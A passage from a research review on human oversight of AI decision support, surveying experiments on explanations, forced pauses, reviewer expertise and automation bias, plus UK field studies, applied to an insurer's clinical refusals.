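The displays that helped people most when the AI was right also harmed them most when it was wrong. This happens because the system explains whatever answer it has already given. In the mole experiment, one model classified the image and a language model then wrote a justification. For one harmless mole that had been classified as melanoma, the justification included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Irregular moles can be harmless, so this description could be fairly accurate and still support the wrong answer.

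An explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it looks different in the two cases. The rationale for refusing the knee scan, "No physiotherapy found; the policy requires six weeks", reads the same whether the patient had no physiotherapy or the software skipped the letter on page 14. A fluent explanation can make matters worse because it fills in gaps that might have made a reader suspicious. People who know little about the subject have nothing else to judge the answer by. Lead author Orson Xu says in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026) that for them the explanation "may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

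Written explanations still raised overall accuracy the most in the experiment, by 7.7 points against 4.8 for confidence alone, because the AI was right 83% of the time. Compared with confidence alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, explanations would be the better display whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But if accepting one of the AI's mistakes did five times as much harm as rejecting a right answer, that threshold would rise to about 87%, which is higher than the AI's accuracy in the experiment. An explanation can therefore raise accuracy and still be a bad choice for a decision such as refusing care.

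Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs. Wrong advice hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. This may be partly because their accuracy had little room to fall, since without AI they put the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases. Written explanations raised accuracy by 17.7 points and confidence alone raised it by about 26, though the difference could be due to chance.

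Two smaller experiments also found little benefit from explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, but the explanation made them more confident. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), people agreed with an AI's parole recommendations in 56.6% of cases when given explanations of how fair the recommendations were and in 58.9% without them, but the difference was not significant.

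### When explanations and sources are easy to check

Explanations can reduce overreliance if checking them is easier than doing the task. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants that found this pattern using mazes, where following a suggested route is much quicker than finding one. Similarly, if the software recommends approval because of eight weeks of physiotherapy and links to page 14, a reviewer can open the page and confirm the treatment in seconds.

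A recommendation is much harder to check when it rests on something being absent. No link can prove that a 16-page fax contains no physiotherapist's letter, so the reviewer has to read all 16 pages, which is about as much work as deciding the case from scratch. Many refusals rest on missing evidence, so explanations are likely to help least with the decisions where a mistake does most harm. The screen can help most by narrowing the search, for instance by listing the pages the software couldn't read.

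Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) directly tested how sources affect reliance in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, with 308 people who answered factual questions using a language model. As in the earlier work, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the model also supplied sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. This is a good reason to put source evidence on the reviewer's screen, though a contradiction or a doubtful source is easier to notice in a short answer than in a medical file.

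*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result for explanations. In the experiment, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the AI's errors.

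Their detailed results only weakly support that conclusion. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain answer, so the reasoning doesn't seem to have helped them catch errors. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, which meant that radiologists who saw the reasoning got better advice. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, step-by-step reasoning brought no significant benefit. It still had an advantage in another check, which adjusted statistically for whether the advice was right.

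With the third format, a list of five possible diagnoses, radiologists accepted the top item 80% of the time when both it and its explanation were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list, though it offers alternatives, can seem complete and discourage people from thinking of possibilities that aren't on it. An insurer that gives its reviewers a list of reasons for refusal might have the same problem.

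Explanations designed for a particular profession may work better. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were slightly but significantly more accurate with explanations made to resemble their own reasoning than with the AI's answer alone. In one part of the study, their accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%.

### Deciding first and forced pauses

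Another approach is to add steps that make people think before they accept an answer. Psychologists call these steps cognitive forcing functions. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they come from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt routine decisions.

Buçinca and colleagues, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions on 199 people recruited online. Participants were shown photographs of meals and asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion and could then change their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how often people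 picked the right ingredient to replace.

| | Right when the AI was wrong | Right over all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| AI's suggestion and explanation at once | 8% | 56% |
| AI's suggestion after a forcing step | 27% | 57% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of AI errors that people avoided, but people still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than they would have without it. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the steps must also have made people reject more of the AI's correct suggestions. The averages imply that accuracy on the questions the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%. Over 100 questions, people would avoid about five more of the AI's mistakes and make about four more of their own. That is hardly worth the extra effort if both kinds of mistake do equal harm, but it would be a large gain if the AI's mistakes were wrongful refusals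 and the new ones were mistaken approvals.

The three steps didn't differ significantly, but this doesn't show that a pause is as good as a first judgment in real work. Participants had the photograph in front of them during the 30 seconds and little else to do, whereas a claims reviewer with a long queue might use the time to answer email.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. The steps did worst with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, for whom Buçinca and colleagues had also found smaller benefits. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some forcing steps may worsen automation bias. An insurer therefore shouldn't assume that a step that helps reviewers who enjoy effortful thinking will also help the others, who need it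 most.

In both of their experiments, Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants either to decide alone and then see the AI's advice, or to decide with the advice on screen and then reconsider with it hidden. Final accuracy was the same in either order, for laypeople and for doctors. But more people just followed the AI when they saw its advice first, so they were right only on cases where the AI was right. Among laypeople, the share who did this rose by an average of 8.4 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The largest rise among doctors was 19 points, when they saw a written explanation before forming a view.

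The order made no difference to final accuracy, so Xu and colleagues seem to overstate the result when they call it "clear evidence" for letting people decide first. Spitzer and colleagues also cite contrary research, in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they arrived before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but did little afterwards. A doctor who has settled on an answer may stick to it, so committing early can lead doctors to reject the AI's good advice as well as its errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each one-point increase in people's initial confidence cut the odds that they would adopt a conflicting AI recommendation by about 42%.

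Having the reviewer decide before seeing the AI's proposal seems most worthwhile for proposed refusals, where the AI's errors do more harm than the reviewer's. Storing that first judgment is also useful for audit, whether or not deciding first improves accuracy.

### Having to justify a decision

People who expect to answer for a decision might examine the evidence more carefully. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) by making some participants answerable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong directions from the computer aid.

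The effect was less clear among professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found that holding some of them accountable didn't significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. But that feeling wasn't randomly assigned, so careful pilots may simply feel more accountable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

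What reviewers expect to be blamed for probably affects their decisions. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026) asked US laypeople and German doctors to judge a fictional doctor's treatment decision. Both groups thought better of the doctor for accepting AI advice that matched standard care. When the AI recommended unusual care, accepting or rejecting it made no significant difference. A reviewer who expects such judgments has good reason to follow the AI when it recommends standard care, which is sometimes wrong for a particular patient.

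An insurer that wants accountability to improve accuracy should therefore hold reviewers answerable for reading the evidence and reaching the right decision.

### The approval action and the recorded rationale

None of these experiments isolates the effect of an approval action or a recorded rationale on error detection. To do that, researchers would have to give two groups the same cases and AI output, and have only one group sign each case or write a reason. The accountability studies come closest, but expecting someone to question your work later is different from having to record a reason.

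The evidence about the effort of disagreeing is better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work. This supports the official advice to make overriding as easy as approving. Asking for a reason for both approvals and overrides may not be enough to equalise the effort, because typing "criteria not met" is quicker than explaining the letter on page 14.

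Requiring a written reason could improve accuracy if the reviewer has to find something in order to write it. A reviewer has to check the notes to answer "Which page shows how much physiotherapy the patient had?", but can answer "Why do you agree?" by copying the AI's explanation. Research on forcing steps makes this idea plausible, but it is still an untested guess.

The value of both features is much clearer for audit, since they show who released a decision and why. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists gave reasons when they changed their reading of a mammogram after seeing AI output. Some said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others that they trusted it more than themselves. A supervisor could learn only from these reasons which trainees had looked at the image again, because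 both groups made the same kind of change.

Such records have limits, because people can invent a respectable reason after deciding, or not know what swayed them. The insurer should keep the approval action in any case, because human-in-the-loop review requires one.

### How the features compare

Most of these experiments used volunteers, simplified tasks and frequent AI errors. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks that resembled their own work. Five of the nine studies that found the bias used online workers with no stake in the task. Real reviewers should therefore do better than these volunteers in some respects, but they also face long queues and rare errors, which few of the experiments reproduced. The times in the table are partly estimates because the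 experiments seldom measured how much time a feature would take in daily work.

| Feature | Best test | Size of the effect | Cost in time | How far it carries over to real work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy and a case-by-case rating | Qazi and colleagues: 72 doctors, half the advice wrong | Reasoning score 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9) | A glance, plus three model runs per case | Plausible for doctors, but weaker if errors are rare or the rating models share them |
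| Written explanation | Xu and colleagues: 623 laypeople | Compared with confidence alone, +4.8 points when the AI was right and −6.5 when it was wrong | About half a minute for 130 extra words | A serious warning for non-experts; less clear for specialists |
| Source evidence | Kim and colleagues: 308 people | Less reliance on wrong answers | Seconds to open one page, but much longer to confirm that something is missing | Good when the evidence is in the file and the link leads straight to it |
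| Judgment before seeing the AI's answer | Xu and colleagues: 623 laypeople and 153 doctors | No difference in final accuracy; up to 19 points fewer doctors who simply followed the AI | A full reading of the case without help | Moderate; most useful for proposed refusals |
| Forced pause | Buçinca and colleagues: 199 people, three forcing steps combined | Right on 27% of the AI's errors instead of 8%; no overall gain | 30 seconds per case, or 12 minutes over 24 files | Doubtful, because busy reviewers can spend the pause on something else |
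| Having to justify a decision | Skitka and colleagues (2000), and the earlier study of airline pilots | Fewer errors in the 2000 study; no significant effect on the pilots | A minute or two per written reason | Uncertain; depends on what reviewers are answerable for |
| Approval action and recorded rationale | No direct test; the closest is the annotation experiment with 2,784 people | Unknown for the steps themselves; people corrected fewer errors when correcting took more work | Seconds to sign, plus the time to write a reason | Clear value for audit; unproven for accuracy |

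## Experiments on the reviewer's competence

Reviewers left many wrong outputs uncorrected even with the best screens in these experiments, so it also matters who the reviewers are. The EU's AI Act requires "necessary competence" without defining it. That could mean knowledge of the subject, experience, training in AI, or freedom from the bias that the reviewer is supposed to catch. The evidence is strongest for experience, although very experienced reviewers still accepted many wrong outputs in some experiments. Researchers have hardly tested whether training in AI helps. In the largest experiment on discrimination, people passed on a biased system's preferences even if they worked in a relevant profession or received an explicit warning.

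### Experienced radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists gave each image a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that helps doctors decide on next steps. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

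| Radiologists | Number | Chose the right category when the suggestion was right | Chose the right category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which published the study. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, they were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced radiologists, but they still chose the wrong category for more than half of those images.

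When the suggestion was right, the three groups did about equally well. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy could therefore miss most of the benefit of experience, which is that experienced people correct far more of the system's errors. With 30% of suggestions wrong, as in the test, overall accuracy works out at about 71% for the very experienced group and 62% for the inexperienced one. If only 5% were wrong and people responded in the same way, the figures would be about 80% and 77%.

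The drops in the table are a poor guide to what happens in a real clinic. The AI system was simulated, its error rate was far higher than a hospital should accept, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The figures also compare images with right suggestions to images with wrong ones, so the 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. The size of the very experienced group's advantage is also uncertain because the group had only five people.

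### When expertise protects

Experiments that include unaided readings measure the harm more directly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one in which ten readers from the UK's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. A likely reason is that they looked at the relevant areas less often and for less time when the AI had not marked them, according to eye-tracking results reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers could recognise many of these cancers, since they found them without help, but their expertise was of little use on areas they barely looked at.

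*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes another experiment, in which extensive experience seems to have protected readers completely from the AI's false alarms. Nine readers looked for cerebral aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's blood vessels, on scans where the AI had sometimes marked something harmless. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with these false alarms as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

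The samples are tiny, but the difference from the mammography results has a plausible explanation. An expert who sees a mark on a blood vessel can look at that spot and judge whether it is an aneurysm. A suggested BI-RADS category sums up a judgment about the whole image, so there is no single spot to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify, and that non-specialists and junior trainees more often agree with wrong output. If this carries over to insurance, a knee specialist's expertise will help more in checking "this scan shows a torn ligament" than in checking "no physiotherapy found".

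Knowing that the adviser is a machine may matter less than one would expect. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. Reviewers therefore need, among other things, the ordinary professional skill of questioning a confident colleague.

Reviewers also need to act on their scepticism. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on the AI overall but relied on it more when its advice was correct. The dermatologists may have done better because they were classifying images in their own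 field, but the tasks were too different for a fair comparison.

Citations can persuade even doctors to accept wrong advice from an AI system. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When its advice was wrong, the physicians kept their own correct answer 92% of the time if the advice had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time if a citation seemed to support it. Supporting citations also made them much more likely to adopt correct advice (77% versus 34%), so a rule telling doctors to ignore citations would do harm. A reviewer needs to be able to tell whether the cited study applies to the patient.

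Inexperienced people also have the most to gain from AI. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a Taiwanese study of collapsed lung detection in which the most junior readers improved most with AI, but warns that the same group is the most easily misled. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found AI support especially promising for inexperienced clinicians. Its participants were right in 62.5% of cases when the system suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40.0% when it didn't. An insurer could reasonably let junior clinicians use the software to learn the criteria, but making them the final reviewers of refusals would be riskier.

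### The trial of doctors with AI training

Before their trial of the traffic-light rating, Qazi and colleagues tested doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

That earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual resources. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

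| | Recommendations unaltered | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the planted errors lowered the doctors' scores in the cases with errors by about 28 points for reasoning and about 37 points for the first-choice diagnosis. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the doctors in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. The effect on those who read a wrong recommendation may therefore have been larger.

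Doctors in the trial still did worse when given wrong advice, despite 20 hours of training. The trial doesn't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. Untrained doctors might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 25. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to training or no training, and then give half of each group some wrong recommendations.

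Related trials can't supply the missing comparison. The trial of the traffic-light rating enrolled only AI-trained doctors, as did *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, which studied 60. Until someone runs that comparison, practice with system failures, which the EDPS recommends, has better support than a general course on how language models work. A certificate from either kind of training shouldn't count as proof that a reviewer will notice a wrong refusal.

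### Skill at working with AI

People who are good at a task are not always the ones who do it best with AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed how 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. They estimated each person's ability to solve problems alone and with the AI. The two abilities were related, but at least 38% of the variation in people's ability with the AI could not be predicted from their ability alone. People who were better at working out what the AI knew benefited more from it, although they were no better at solving problems alone.

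These people could question the AI and ask it to try again, whereas a claims reviewer usually gets a recommendation and a reason, with no chance to reply. Riedl and Weidmann therefore also reanalysed data from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, an experiment on explanations by Bansal and colleagues in which people received the AI's advice but could not respond to it. People with AI did worse than people without it on every question the AI got wrong. They also varied almost as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as they did in judgment.

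Two clinicians might score equally well on knee files without the software, but one of them might defer to it far more than the other. An insurer hiring reviewers would miss this difference if it tested candidates only on unaided cases. It would have to give them some files where the software's recommendation is right and some where it is wrong.

### When the AI outperforms the expert

An expert who can catch the AI's errors may also change many of its right answers to wrong ones if the expert is less accurate than the AI.

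*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer does. People with AI did better than people alone. But they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered a small effect.

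The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They found no significant difference between types of participant, so being called an expert matters less than being better than the system at the task.

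*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found results similar to those of the 2024 analysis in an almost entirely different set of studies. It used AI agents to collect newer experiments, all with generative AI, and by 26 October 2026 the agents had extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. The agents may have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

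Trials with doctors have had similar results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, and that GPT-4 alone did better than physicians with or without access to it. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, a trial on kidney disease, clinicians did much better with GPT-5's suggestions than without them, but still much worse than GPT-5 alone. The same paper reports that in a trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors working with an AI system designed for collaboration came closer to matching the system's performance.

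| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds (from the 2024 analysis) | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (from the 2024 analysis) | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnostic reasoning score (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Diagnosis (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 90% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first |
| Kidney disease, right diagnosis among the top three | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% |

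None of the three medical trials used a model released in 2026, so the gap between doctors and the best current models is probably wider than the table shows. But the trials used written cases for which someone had already gathered the relevant facts. Software that reasons better than a doctor about such cases can still go wrong when part of a patient's record is unreadable.

### What a less accurate reviewer can add

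Suppose the insurer's software proposes 1,000 refusals, of which 950 are correct. A clinician who judges the same files alone is right 90% of the time, whether the software is right or wrong. If the clinician overrides the software whenever they disagree, they correct 45 of its 50 errors but change 95 correct refusals to mistaken approvals.

If the clinician may override the software only after finding a specific fact it missed, such as the letter on page 14, the overrides correct 20 errors and create 2 in this invented example. The last column counts a wrongful refusal as five times as harmful as a mistaken approval.

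| Rule for the clinician | Wrongful refusals left | Mistaken approvals | Total errors | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 | 50 | 250 |
| Override only for a missed fact | 30 | 2 | 32 | 152 |
| Override after any disagreement | 5 | 95 | 100 | 120 |

The clinician is less accurate than the software, and overriding the software after any disagreement doubles the number of errors. That rule still does the least harm here, because wrongful refusals are much more harmful than mistaken approvals. If they were less than about 3.7 times as harmful, the narrower rule would be better. An insurer should therefore not drop clinician review of refusals just because its software is more accurate than the clinicians.

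As the software improves, a reviewer's general impression becomes a weaker reason to override it. Facts the software never had remain just as useful, and a clinician can get them by phoning the doctor's office or checking the original for pages that were unreadable in the file. This suggests dividing the work between the reviewer and the software instead of having both judge the same file. In the 2026 analysis, experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task had better results than the others, including when the combination was compared with the better of the two alone. This is only an association, since the experiments also differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled tests.

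For the knee scan, the software could compare the documented treatment with the policy's criteria, while the clinician checks that the file is complete and considers whether the criteria suit this patient. The clinician needs to know enough about knees to recognise an unusual case, but doesn't need to be better than the software at routine ones.

### The Commission's experiment on discrimination

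The AI Act expects overseers to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people with relevant jobs prevent a biased system from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which involved 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany.

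The researchers first had 528 members of the public, the "applicants", add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they chose how much of a loan's proceeds to pay back. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had done.

- 460 professionals decided without AI.
- 474 saw advice from a "fair" AI, which did not use gender or nationality.
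- 477 saw advice from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, and showed them its preferences. Even so, these professionals followed the generic AI as often as others followed the fair one. Neither AI had much influence. When the AI graded one applicant two grades higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI's advice.

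This small influence was enough to change who the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

The EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's unit for design and behavioural research, summarised the result as overseers largely ignoring the AI's advice. Gaudeul and colleagues see this as aversion to algorithms, the opposite of automation bias. The professionals were still not good overseers, because they ignored fair and unfair advice alike. An auditor who saw only how often they overrode the generic AI might have mistaken this for independent judgement.

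The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, about equally in all three groups, although Gaudeul and colleagues had worried that AI advice, even from a fair system, might give people more room to act on their prejudices. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 volunteers from the experiment tended to put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The experiment is only weak evidence about real recruiters, because they meet candidates and answer for the result, and because adding up numbers is unlike most jobs. Still, professional experience and a warning about bias, which many employers would rely on, weren't enough in this experiment.

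An insurer needs a separate test for bias, because testing reviewers' knowledge of knees won't reveal it. It could give different reviewers two versions of a test file that differ only in the patient's sex or name, and compare the decisions across many such files. It could also check whether reviewers override refusals more readily for some groups of patients than for others, after allowing for differences in medical needs.

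### What a competence requirement should specify

Requiring only "a qualified expert" leaves out most of what these experiments measured. The insurer should first set a minimum score on test files that candidates decide without the software, since a medical licence doesn't show that someone can judge a knee file. For refusals, the experiments on radiologists support preferring people with long experience of the task, at least for the final signature.

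The requirement should then cover performance with the software. Candidates would review files with both right and wrong recommendations, and the insurer would set a maximum for the share of wrong recommendations they miss and for the share of right ones they wrongly change. The wrong recommendations should include omissions, such as an unflagged emergency or a page the software skipped, because experts can fail to look for these.

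Reviewers also need to know what counts as a good reason to override. The insurer could tell them to act on a documented fact that the software missed, and tell them how far to trust their clinical judgment when they have no such fact. To set that guidance, the insurer has to measure reviewers' accuracy against the software's and decide whether wrongly overriding the software or wrongly accepting its output does more harm. Reviewers who check for discrimination also need some legal knowledge. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that, in the EU, these reviewers should apply non-discrimination law instead of the provider's statistical measure of fairness.

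Several of these conclusions are still guesses. No trial described here tested whether trained reviewers catch more of an AI's errors than untrained ones, or measured how long the benefit of training lasts. Most of the evidence on experience comes from people reading images, so it is uncertain how much better a veteran claims reviewer does than a new one when the decisive evidence is a letter missing from the file. The experiments also don't show that people who pass a test with planted errors catch more natural errors at work. An insurer could start to answer that last question by comparing its reviewers' test scores with how many of their refusals patients later overturn on appeal, provided it also has experts recheck some refusals that nobody appealed.

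## Field studies and surveys of human review

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted wrong advice and counted how often people accepted it. Field studies examine review as part of somebody's job, with a long queue, real consequences and only the mistakes the system makes on its own. They are more realistic, but usually nobody knows which outputs were wrong, so they can seldom measure what share of the errors reviewers caught. Surveys provide even less direct evidence, because they record what organisations believe about their own checks.

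### What UK companies say

In early 2025, interviewers working for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) telephoned 3,500 companies, of which 700 used AI. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026) reports that 84% of those 700 applied at least some human input or checking to AI outputs, and 67% applied a significant amount. 2% said they applied none.

The interviewers spoke to whoever was responsible for technology at each company. That person may know the company's policy well, but probably doesn't know how carefully a colleague read a ChatGPT draft. Longer interviews with 100 of the companies suggest that much of the checking is informal. Most of those using AI said that somebody always reviewed the output, though one large industrial company that used ChatGPT to save time said, "There is no oversight required." The reviewer was usually the employee who had asked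 for the output, and only a few companies had a set procedure, such as a checklist.

The survey also combines very different kinds of checking. Most of the companies used AI for text, and an employee who asks for a blog post and then edits it has checked an AI output. Such editing is weak evidence about how a reviewer treats a stranger's job application or medical claim. DSIT also left health care and public administration out of its sample.

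The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" because a person is involved. If that person only clicks a button, the label is wrong and the true figure is higher.

### What the regulator found in recruitment

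For *Recruitment rewired*, published in 2026, the ICO gathered evidence on recruitment from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Typically, software scores candidates' answers or test results, and a hiring manager views the scores on a dashboard and selects people for the next stage. Most employers considered this decision support because a manager made every selection.

In the *Meaningful human involvement* chapter of its report, the ICO says it frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, although a person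 clicked on each one.

The employers took part voluntarily, and those that agree to talk to a regulator may be more careful than others. The ICO didn't audit them or examine what happened to candidates, so it can't say how many suitable people the tools rejected. In a survey by the background-checking company Zinc, which the ICO cites, 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals said they fully automated rejections.

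### Why both findings can be true

DSIT counted companies, while the ICO looked at how companies treated individual candidates. A company can do a lot of checking and still leave most of its decisions unchecked.

The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Suppose its software marks 500 candidates green and 9,500 red, and that managers spend ten minutes on each green application and five seconds on each red one. They spend 83 hours reading green applications and 13 hours rejecting red ones. The company could truthfully report significant checking to DSIT's interviewer, since careful reading takes up 86% of its review time, even though 95% of the candidates got five seconds each. The company bought the software to avoid reading every application carefully, which for the red ones would take nearly 1,600 hours, or about a year's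 work for one person.

The managers also have a reason to concentrate on the green candidates. A bad hire costs the company money and will be obvious within months, whereas nobody will find out that a rejected candidate would have been excellent. US insurance laws instead direct human attention to refusals, by letting software approve requests but reserving medical refusals for clinicians. The recruitment findings suggest that, without such a rule, reviewers will mostly examine favourable decisions, because their employer has to deal with the consequences of those.

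### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

Reviewers who do look at the outputs may lose interest after a few weeks, which a single experimental session can't show. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 students used for exercises. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote comments on how the assistant should have behaved. This was human-on-the-loop oversight, because the students had already seen the assistant's answers.

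A researcher sat in on the tutors' weekly meetings, and the tutors completed four questionnaires and discussed the work in two workshops. They found the workload manageable and had plenty of freedom in how to do it, but they had three main complaints:

- **Repetition.** They called the work boring and tiring, and one reached the point of not wanting to read any more conversations.
- **Invisible impact.** They didn't know whether their comments changed anything. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them affect students, so the team used them to change the assistant only once.
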